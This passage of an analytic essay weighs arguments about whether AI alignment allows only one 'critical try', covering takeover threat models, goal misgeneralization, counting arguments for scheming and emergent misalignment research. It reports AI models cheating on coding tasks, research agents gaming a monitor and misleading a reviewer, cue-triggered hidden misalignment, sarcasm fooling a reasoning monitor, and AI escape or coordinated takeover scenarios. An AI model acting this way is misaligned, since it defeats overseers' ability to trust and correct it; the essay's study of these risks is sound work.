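Max Harms of MIRI (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replied that the book's argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. He noted that in the book's fictional scenario an AI called Sable cannot improve itself much until people have already lost control, and said Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it this way on purpose. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. We have spacecraft and relevant experience, but we get only one attempt to deflect it because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. He argued that work on weaker AI helps in the same way, by letting developers practise on "related goals that are likely easier", but that a weak system's failed takeover attempt doesn't give anyone experience with a system strong enough to succeed.

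The asteroid comparison assumes the point in dispute. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), a later essay on the same theme, observed that an asteroid sets a time limit. With enough warning, a space agency could launch one mission, see it fail and launch another. Harms's asteroid allows a single attempt only because he stipulated that astronomers found it late, which is equivalent to a fast takeoff.

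In the comments under Harms's reply, Collier withdrew her suggestion that the book needs a classic intelligence explosion, but she still thought it needs a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous system and earlier ones. One of her reasons was that taking over the world is a "two-place function": success depends on the world as well as on the AI, so there is no fixed level of intelligence at which a system becomes capable of it. For example, a plan that relies on new biotechnology might fail without long laboratory experiments, however clever the planner. Collier expected a wide range of systems that outperform human experts but could not overthrow humanity alone. The outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AI systems respond.

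Her other reason was the story of Sable. Its engineers have it think for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time it works out how to steer its own training and get past its restrictions. Defenders of the book replied that existing models already show weaker forms of this behaviour, such as rewriting tests to cheat at coding tasks. Collier asked why the lessons developers have learned from those models would not then help them contain Sable.

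Her question poses a dilemma for the book, since either Sable is new, which is a discontinuity, or it resembles its predecessors and we can learn about it from them. A third possibility is that an ability improves gradually while a particular safeguard fails all at once, just as a burglar who slowly gets better at picking locks will one night open a given lock for the first time. One commenter imagined an overseer with no sense of humour that reads a model's reasoning. If the model starts to use sarcasm, the overseer may not notice that its words have changed meaning. This shows that safeguards can fail without a jump in ability and without much warning. It doesn't show that all of them will fail, or that developers who have seen one fail will learn nothing about the others.

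Harms then conceded that the book does not prove that extinction is certain, because nobody knows what state alignment research will be in when someone first builds a superintelligence. Collier had already said she would accept that building one carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. They therefore agreed that the probability of catastrophe is too high to accept, and that the book fails to establish that catastrophe is almost certain.

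Matthew Barnett, who also replied to Harms, rejected the idea of a critical try altogether. He thought the argument seems to depend on an intelligence explosion, because without one there is no particular system that developers must get right. AI systems would gradually take on more control through ordinary economic and political processes, and developers could release imperfect systems, observe their failures and correct the next version. He compared this to genetic engineering. If each generation of engineered humans were somewhat more capable than the last, engineered humans would eventually surpass everyone else in every respect, but nobody would build "the superhuman" on a particular day.

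Another participant answered that a critical try is any system that people could no longer contain if it turned out to be misaligned, rather than a particular level of intelligence. A critic who accepts this definition can deny that such a system will ever exist, because checks and balances will keep pace with AI. Or the critic can argue that by the time one exists, people will be good enough at alignment, perhaps with help from earlier AI systems, to succeed on the first try. Barnett's argument is about whether a critical try will happen, while Collier and Harms disputed the value of practice on weaker systems, which determines how likely a critical try would be to fail.

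### The argument from iteration

Barnett and two colleagues from the start-up Mechanize set out the argument at greater length that November. Mechanize builds training environments meant to help AI systems automate work, so it would lose business if governments halted AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. That is a reason to check the company's claims carefully, but not to reject them.

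Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that cars, planes and electricity became safe through trial and error. They argue that AI would be an exception only if it passed instantly from being too weak to resist control to being able to destroy humanity. Otherwise there will be a long middle range. They place Microsoft in that range today, since nobody could easily shut the company down, but it could not take over the world either. AI systems will enter the same range, and while they are in it people can observe problems and correct course. For evidence that this works, they cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI's language models became much easier to control. OpenAI never found a single solution to alignment. It released models, saw what went wrong and patched it. (The essay also charges that the book's theory makes no testable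 predictions.)

Microsoft shows that the middle range exists, but it is a poor guide to what would happen there. The company can act only through people, and almost none of them would help it destroy humanity, so its good behaviour doesn't depend on outsiders finding and correcting a hostile goal. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) asks how much our comfort with powerful groups of people depends on their motives and how much on other restraints, and whether those restraints would also apply to AI. We would need to answer these questions before using Microsoft to predict how AI would behave.

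The record of language models is better evidence, because it concerns AI and shows developers learning from mistakes. But every failure in it was survivable, so it doesn't show how well those lessons would apply to a system that could take over. The record is also mixed. Microsoft largely eliminated the hostility of "Sydney", a version of its Bing chatbot that became notorious in 2023. But a commenter under Harms's reply noted that AI companies released several later models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, knowing that they sometimes cheated on the tasks users gave them. The companies had not been able to fix the problem in time for release. The commenter expected this fault to become less common, and Collier thought companies could fix it if they made it a priority. If she is right, gradual progress lets developers correct faults but doesn't guarantee that they will.

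Yudkowsky and Soares answer the hope that slow progress will help with an analogy to people trying to enslave dragons. It would not matter much whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, they argue, because the grown dragons would act together to burn their captors. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we know nothing about whether slower growth would make them safer. A more basic fault is that the analogy assumes the years spent raising the dragons have no effect on what they want. If that were true of AI, slow progress would be little comfort, but Yudkowsky and Soares needed to defend that assumption.

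### Irreversible failure and insufficient practice

People who say that humanity gets only one chance may mean that nobody can try again after a critical try fails. This is true by definition, since a critical try is one where failure means permanent loss of control. Or they may mean that practice on weaker systems can't prepare developers well enough for the first dangerous one. That claim could be false.

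In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before it. He accused Yudkowsky of often treating the two claims as the same.

Carlsmith argues that having only one chance does not by itself make catastrophe likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker would not get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. Even when the stakes are extinction, the probability matters. A small experiment near a supervolcano might conceivably set off an eruption that kills everyone, but the experiment is not a serious risk if existing evidence makes this extremely improbable. People also sometimes succeed at complex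 projects on the first attempt. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, where engineers learned enough from similar but less dangerous situations to be confident before the real one.

The risk from a critical try is the probability that one happens multiplied by the probability that the system is misaligned when it does. Irreversibility means there is no second attempt after a failure, but it is not evidence about either probability. If a critical try is certain and the system has a one-in-a-million chance of being misaligned, the risk is one in a million. Only the claim that practice is insufficient gives a reason to raise the probability of misalignment, so the case for a high probability of catastrophe depends on that claim.

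In *Irretrievability*, published in May 2026, Yudkowsky says that earlier learning helps but may not help enough. His examples include two space probes and the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, NASA sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. Its engineers had provided a way to make repairs, but the mistake disabled it. In 1993, NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, accumulated for eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had earlier probes to learn from and could test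 parts in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but no test reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity.

The two probes show different ways that practice can fall short. Developers might lose the ability to correct an AI, as NASA lost its link to Viking. Or a fault might appear only under conditions that no test reproduces, and for an AI the hardest condition to reproduce is a real opportunity to take over. The examples are weaker evidence of how often this happens. Viking 1 was also a success, since it worked on Mars for six years although nobody could reach it to fix it. One commenter on the essay similarly argued that war often allows no second attempt, yet one side often succeeds. Another asked whether an AI trying to take over would face the same problem, since its first attempt might be its last. The reply was that people might catch one AI without permanently preventing others from trying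 later.

Yudkowsky's defenders complained that critics keep refuting a claim he does not make, that developers can learn nothing. Others replied that if developers can learn something, the disagreement is about how much of that knowledge will carry over from weaker AI to stronger AI, which the essay's historical examples can't settle. The second group seems right. Analogies can make it plausible that practice on weaker AI will not be enough, but a high estimate of the risk requires evidence about AI itself.

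### An illustration with five generations

A simple model shows how much depends on whether lessons carry over. The numbers are invented. Suppose that developers build five generations of AI, and that a misaligned system in each generation would have a 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100 percent chance of taking over if it tried. There is no jump from powerless to all-powerful. Suppose also that a misaligned system always tries, and that if it fails, people carry on to the next generation. If a is a generation's chance of success and m is its chance of being misaligned, the total risk is

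1 − (1 − a₁m₁)(1 − a₂m₂)(1 − a₃m₃)(1 − a₄m₄)(1 − a₅m₅).

If every generation has an independent 50 percent chance of being misaligned, humanity survives all five with probability 1 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 28 percent, so the total risk is about 72 percent. The table gives the result under other assumptions.

| Assumption about misalignment | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Independent 50% chance in every generation | 72% |
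| The chance starts at 50% and halves with each generation | 12.5% |
| The chance halves up to the fourth generation, then returns to 50% | 55% |
| 50% chance of one flaw that every generation shares and nobody repairs | 50% |
| The same shared flaw, but developers find and repair it after the second generation tries to take over and fails | 5% |

Takeover ability rises in the same steps in every row, but the risk ranges from 5 to 72 percent. Gradual progress by itself doesn't reduce the risk here. If developers had jumped straight from the first generation to the fifth, with the same 50 percent chance of misalignment, the risk would have been 50 percent instead of 72, because intermediate systems only add occasions for disaster when developers learn nothing from them. If developers do learn, so that the chance of misalignment halves with each system built, the gradual path is safer, with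 a risk of 12.5 percent compared with 25 percent for the jump.

Yudkowsky's view is closest to the case where the chance of misalignment returns to 50 percent in the last generation. There, developers learn a great deal, but their methods stop working on the system that is sure to succeed if it tries, and the total is still 55 percent. Barnett's view is closest to the case of steady halving. We can't tell which view is right from developers' improvement over the first few generations, because the two cases are identical until the fifth.

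If every generation shares a flaw, developers could discover it in a weak system, so long as it shows. In the table's last row, I assume that the first generation doesn't try to take over because it has no chance, and that the second does try and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. The risk is half of that, or 5 percent. If misaligned systems instead behaved well until they were certain to win, as Bostrom feared, developers would see nothing wrong until the fifth generation, and the risk would be 50 percent. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) gives top priority to building and testing safeguards that would let developers correct course if they found that they had built a misaligned model. This strategy can work only if people detect the flaw while they can still correct it.

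Collier's point about the "two-place function" applies to the model's other factor, the chance of taking over. That chance depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI, so better defences would lower it. If they halved every generation's chance of success and each generation still had an independent 50 percent chance of being misaligned, the total risk would fall from 72 to about 43 percent.

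Development would not necessarily end with the fifth generation either. A commenter on *Irretrievability* noted that surviving the first critical try leaves a second and a third, and that the risk of each must shrink fast enough for humanity to survive them all. Suppose the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each try is safer than the one before, but the chance of surviving the first n tries is 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving every try never falls below one half, however many there are. When the tries are independent and none is certain to fail, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risks add up to a finite number. Developers would therefore need to keep reducing the risk fast enough, or stop building more dangerous systems.

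### Decisive advantage without a jump

The model assumes that some generation of AI systems will eventually be able to take over. Barnett denies that any single system will be able to, so we need to know how humans could permanently lose control if abilities rise smoothly and many developers have similar systems.

A single project might still get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that this could happen even if AI developed like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and he thought a great power with a thirty-year lead in technology could have conquered the world. At the faster speed, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage, and leads of that length are fairly common. A project could extend its lead by keeping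 its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage this way at 30 percent or more.

He soon withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Faster research makes a short lead in time more valuable, but it also shortens the lead that a given number of discoveries provides. Suppose the leading project has made 100 discoveries that its rival hasn't, and the rival makes 100 a year, so it is one year behind. If research becomes ten times faster, the rival can make those discoveries in about five weeks, and the project would need 1,000 secret discoveries to stay a year ahead.

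This correction weakens Kokotajlo's argument but does not refute its conclusion. One reader asked whether military power might depend on the number of secret discoveries rather than the time a rival needs to match them, and Kokotajlo accepted that it might. He still thought a decisive advantage was more likely than in past periods of rapid growth, because leaks and spying would probably not speed up as much as research. Christiano had objected that a company that hoarded its inventions would fall behind companies that traded, because it would need others' inventions and equipment. But he accepted that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. A decisive advantage without a jump is therefore more plausible for a state than for a company, unless the company has a state's support or gains control of one.

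### Many systems acting together

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected a slow takeoff to produce many competing AI systems. Developers would license copies for different uses, and rivals would have time to catch up. They thought such a world would be less exposed to a treacherous turn or any other single point of failure.

Carlsmith agrees that people should try to keep any single AI from becoming able to take over, but he thinks this may not be enough. A country might need a superintelligent system to defend its networks against a superintelligent hacker. It might need another to supervise AI assistants whose behaviour people can't follow, and AI-controlled weapons to deter a rival that has them. No single system could then defeat the rest, but together they might hold more power than everyone else combined. Carlsmith says the systems have a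 "coordination" advantage if they could all coordinate against humanity and would succeed if they did. The first time AI systems have this advantage is also a critical try, even though no single system could take over alone.

A coordinated takeover needs more things to go wrong than a takeover by one system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it requires five systems from different developers to be misaligned. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of being misaligned, the chance that all five are is about 3 percent. If the developers used the same methods, so that the systems tend to share flaws, it could be as high as 50 percent. The misaligned systems would also have to communicate without people noticing and agree on a plan. Collier asked why we should expect even the copies of Sable to stay perfectly aligned with one another throughout a takeover. Carlsmith suggests ways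 to make coordination harder, such as monitoring the channels AI systems use to communicate and giving some of the defensive work to tools that have no goals of their own. But he doubts that people could keep highly superintelligent systems from coordinating if nobody understood how the systems worked.

AI systems might also disempower humanity without coordinating. In one of Carlsmith's examples, one system escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and later another does the same elsewhere, without either knowing about the other. People may deal with one escape before the next begins if they are six months apart, but may be overwhelmed if they are days apart. A war or natural disaster could make many systems' attempts more likely to succeed at the same time, and a visible attempt by one system could prompt others to join in.

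### Dependence that people cannot undo

Control could also pass to AI without any system, or group of systems, trying to seize it. Suppose a country hands its electricity grid, payments and food distribution to AI over twenty years, perhaps because its rivals are doing the same. At first it can easily reverse each step, because the people who used to do the work are still available. Once they have retired and nobody has replaced them, switching the systems off would cause blackouts and hunger. The country has then lost the option of going back, though there may be no particular day when that happened.

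A reader objected to Barnett that the point of no return could come long before any visible takeover. The reader noted that people already argue against banning AI development because so much stock-market value depends on AI, which was not much of a consideration five years earlier. When Kokotajlo withdrew his argument about technological leads, he likewise wrote that he now paid less attention to decisive strategic advantage and more to points of no return.

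Dependence on AI would be a catastrophe only if the systems people can't do without were also steering the future somewhere people would not choose. Modern societies already depend on electricity without catastrophe. The argument from dependence therefore still needs a premise about what AI systems will do, but it doesn't need the premise that humanity gets only one chance to get AI right. Barnett may be right that no single release has to be flawless, provided that people can correct or withdraw it when it goes wrong, but growing dependence would make that harder with each release.

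## Whether training gives AI systems the goals their developers intend

The danger of a critical try depends on how likely the system is to be misaligned at that point. That likelihood depends on the premise about alignment difficulty, meaning how much work it takes to reliably give a very capable system the intended goals. Without runaway self-modification, this premise has to rest mainly on how developers train AI systems. People can already study that training, so there is more direct evidence about this premise than about whether humanity gets only one chance.

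### How a system learns the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing goals into it. They start with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a scoring rule rewards some of its actions, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly to make rewarded actions more likely. The reward depends only on what the system does, so if two goals would lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same reward, and the reward doesn't favour either. The goals may still lead to different actions in a situation that training never included.

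The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which in training earned the same reward as going for the coin.

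They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, and their formal definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new environment and that its behaviour look goal-directed. To test the second condition, they compare two probabilities of τ, a record of what the agent did. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that record if the agent is pursuing some reward, and the second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is a mechanism without a goal. The condition holds if p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. This excludes agents that have merely become incompetent, which matters because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

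Such a fault is easy to miss because, without a baseline, an agent's score might look like partial success. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59 percent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

The fault was also fairly easy to reduce once researchers knew about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that more randomness helped further. An agent that always moved right would have lost at most 2 percent of its training reward, so even a small penalty changed what the agent learned. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent learned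 to find coins anywhere. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, however, Langosco's agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, though they don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly proves, in more general terms, that if the training situations fit two substantially different goals equally well, training may produce a system that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The proof doesn't establish how often this will happen. The two best-known arguments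 for pessimism, one from counting possible goals and one from evolution, are meant to show that it will happen nearly always.

### The counting argument

According to the counting argument, many goals would produce good behaviour in training and only a few of them are what the developers intended, so a trained system will probably have an unintended goal. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applies this argument to schemers, systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to pass its training, whereas a system that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. There are therefore, in some sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

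Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that an argument of the same form leads to a false conclusion. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. An astronomical number of functions give the right answer on those 992 pairs and arbitrary answers elsewhere. Because there are 19,999 possible sums, a function drawn at random from all of them would get about 5,000 of the remaining problems right. The counting argument therefore implies that the trained network should be useless on new problems, but real networks do learn to add.

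Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but are useless on new data, so these functions can't be left out of the count. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training avoids these bad solutions even though they often lie close to the good ones. It must therefore be much more likely to reach some solutions than others, and an argument that treats them all as equally likely will give the wrong answer.

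Counting also gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is one third if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, one half if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and one quarter if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. The question has no single answer until we specify how the chord is chosen. Similarly, the share of goals that are friendly depends on how we describe the space of goals, and we can only decide which description to use from facts about training.

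Defenders accept that some goals are likelier than others and say that the argument never needed them to be equal. We can weight each goal, for example by how simple it is, and then add up the weights. Suppose that N unintended goals fit the training data, and that each is on average w times as likely as the intended goal. The chance of getting the intended goal is then

1 / (1 + Nw).

If N is a million and w is 1, the chance of the intended goal is about one in a million. If w is one in a billion, the chance is 99.9 percent. Defenders think unintended goals are still more likely on any reasonable weighting. They may be right, but the conclusion now depends on w, which describes what training favours, and counting goals doesn't establish its value. One of their critics noted that most genetic sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would produce something without legs. The number of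 legless sequences doesn't tell us that natural selection favoured legs in mice.

The counting argument is harder to dismiss for schemers than for proxies. Developers can eliminate the proxy "move right" with more varied training, because it stops fitting the data as soon as a few coins appear elsewhere. A schemer fits any data they add, because giving the expected answer serves its purpose. A defender who made this point in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay conceded that it applies only to systems already capable of long-term planning and deception, and that counting is negligible evidence of scheming if we have other reasons to think a system is not scheming. The agents in CoinRun are far too simple to scheme. The argument therefore also needs the premise that training will produce a system with long-term goals of its own, and enough understanding to hide them, before it produces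 one with the intended goals.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their parody refutes one argument for a high probability, but it doesn't support a very low one. They also argue that a goal is only a convenient description of behaviour, so developers need only get the behaviour right in the situations a system is likely to meet. They give the example of a frog that snaps at flies. The small black dots in its pond are usually flies, so its survival doesn't depend on which of the two it is "really" aiming at. But the difference would matter a lot if someone moved the frog to a place with many black dots and no flies. The worry about AI concerns such changes in situation, and it remains whether or not goals exist as separate parts inside a network.

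### What training favours

If the outcome depends on what training favours, it matters whether we can find that out in advance. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training 108 agents in mazes to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal, and the other 96 had one goal followed by a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, which it had not been trained to choose between, and recorded which object it reached first. Each agent made 100 attempts at each of 276 different pairs.

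The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had held back. In about 90 percent of cases, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

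This is good evidence against treating goals as random draws, but it is mixed news for developers. Researchers might learn to predict goals that follow a pattern, and Brown and Young's model of training predicted the agents' preferences fairly well. But the pattern varies with details that would be hard to guess. In one of Langosco's mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in that maze. The persistence of early goals could also help or hinder developers, because companies train language models in several stages, and a good or bad disposition from an early stage might survive later training. It is unknown whether results from small maze agents carry over to language models.

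### The analogy with evolution

The other argument for pessimism draws on natural selection, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. It favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use birth control and sweeten their food with sucralose, which has almost no nutritional value. They pursue things such as sex and sweetness, which used to go together with reproductive success but no longer reliably do in a modern environment. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's goals will be related to its training in an equally complicated way. They conclude that its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it was trained.

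Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution is much cruder than gradient descent. Evolution can act only on the genome, which holds little information compared with the brain and none of what a person learns in a lifetime. It is therefore like a programmer who adjusts a learning procedure and then lets that procedure train the network. Gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. Barnett and colleagues think human learning is a closer parallel, because it also works directly on the connections in the brain. For example, if a child grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, we can very reliably predict that the child will grow to think so too.

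The point about the genome is correct, and it makes how far people have strayed from evolution's "goal" weaker evidence of how far AI will stray from its developers' goals. But it doesn't show that developers get the goals they train for. Gradient descent adjusted every parameter of the CoinRun agent too, and the agent still learned to move right. Adjusting every parameter gives developers fine control over behaviour in training, but they can use it to instil one goal rather than another only if the two goals lead to different behaviour on the training data. The comparison with children also supports both sides, since most children absorb their culture's values, but some grow up to reject them, and adults sometimes abandon them when they move abroad or gain power.

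Barnett and colleagues make a stronger point about current failures. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that flattered users, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler as signs of "alien drives". People do all of these things, which suggests that language models pick up their motives largely from human writing. If so, the range of likely goals is much narrower than the counting argument assumes. It still includes dangerous ones, since human history includes many tyrants.

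MacAskill also objected to the analogy, arguing that evolution was not trying to produce beings that would maximize their descendants in every environment, whereas developers are trying to produce systems with the goals they intend. Developers can also observe a system in many artificial situations, inspect its internal workings, and train away any general desire for power. A defender of the book answered that such objections misunderstand the purpose of the analogy. In the defender's view, evolution and the odd behaviour of existing models support only the modest claim that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. That alone makes alignment hard enough that nobody should attempt it carelessly. The much stronger conclusion also requires that some of the complications are hard to notice, that some are hard to repair, and that some appear only after a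 system has reflected on its goals or built other systems.

This account makes the argument more plausible, but the argument now depends mostly on the added premises. On this account, MacAskill's list describes ways to notice and repair faults, which is what the defender says the dispute is about. Another defender thought the analogy with evolution supports more than this, because people moved from a world with few options to one with many, and a powerful AI would do the same. Developers can't test how a system would behave with the whole world in its power, since a clever system would not believe the test was real. The question is again whether practice on weaker systems is enough, and the analogy can't settle this, because nobody was observing early humans and correcting them.

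### Repairing faults that developers can measure

In the newest large experiment on repairing alignment failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, was published in August with Anthropic's involvement. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users, power-seeking and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about half an hour, and check the result on three to five tests. The agents were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

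Each test score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

A model that rose from 60 to 70 percent had closed a quarter of the gap to 100 percent. The overall score was the geometric mean across the tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another.

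For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every comparison. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 researchers with AI safety experience. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. This comparison is unfair to the researchers because they could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

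These results only mitigate the problem, because much of the gap often remained. When the researchers removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered, the intact versions closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap on flattery. Training against a single test also failed to produce improvements that generalized, which matches the lesson from CoinRun that varied training separates the intended behaviour from a proxy.

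In a smaller trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model, using only about 2,400 training examples. This is the part of the study most relevant to whether weaker systems can help align stronger ones. But the 65 percent is probably somewhat too high, because the winning solution was the best of more than fifty on the same kind of audit the agent was trying to score well on. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

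The study is strong evidence that developers can influence what AI systems do beyond their training examples. It is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to measure, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents themselves were imperfectly aligned. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer who had to approve their plan.

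Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how automated research could fail without any cheating. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, such as judging whether a safety argument covers every important case. If agents make systematic errors on these tasks and people miss them, developers will be confident that a system is aligned when it isn't. The argument is theoretical, but it covers hard-to-check tasks that Chen's tests left out. Chen's agents did well where a test could show whether they had succeeded, and the most dangerous mistakes may occur where no such test exists.

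### Faults that pass the tests

Experiments building on a discovery called emergent misalignment have already produced language models with faults that ordinary tests miss. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. Such models have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. The training data contained 6,000 coding requests and nothing about politics or medicine.

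Emergent misalignment has appeared in several models and after training on data other than code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four model families from two developers on eight open questions, each asked 30 times, and found that alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the effect by training on incorrect advice, and found slightly more misalignment when the errors were subtle than when they were obvious. This is a problem for developers because subtle errors are the most likely to remain in their training data.

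Adding good examples to the training data made misalignment rare on standard questions but did not remove it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on the mixture. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data, no more than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure part of the training data. With only 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, the misaligned share rose to 22 percent for GPT-4o and 31 percent for GPT-4.1.

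In another version, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Models trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 good conversations passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code.

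These results also count against one of Belrose and Pope's reasons for dismissing scheming. They argued that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. The models in Dubiński's experiments changed their behaviour dramatically when the only cue was a formatting instruction. This shows that training can easily produce such conditional behaviour, although the models were not scheming, since nothing suggests that they were pursuing a plan.

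The experiments are limited in that the researchers included the bad data on purpose, and a developer who knows the cue can test for it. The resulting misalignment also appears to be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If that method becomes reliable, developers could check for likely misalignment before they do the training.

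Bad data can also enter training by accident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an experiment using the company's real training environments, some of which allowed Claude to cheat although its instructions prohibited this. After learning to cheat, Claude began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed this by telling the model during training that cheating was welcome because it helped reveal flaws in the environments. Cheating then no longer implied bad character, and the other destructive behaviour stopped.

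Amodei calls this problem solved. Dubiński and colleagues tested the same technique, inoculation prompting, on several sets of bad data. It removed misalignment on the standard questions, but prompts resembling the special instruction could bring it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker when the training data came from the model itself or included its reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic trains. They did not test Anthropic's own procedure, so their results show only how the solution could be incomplete.

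### Amodei's moderate version

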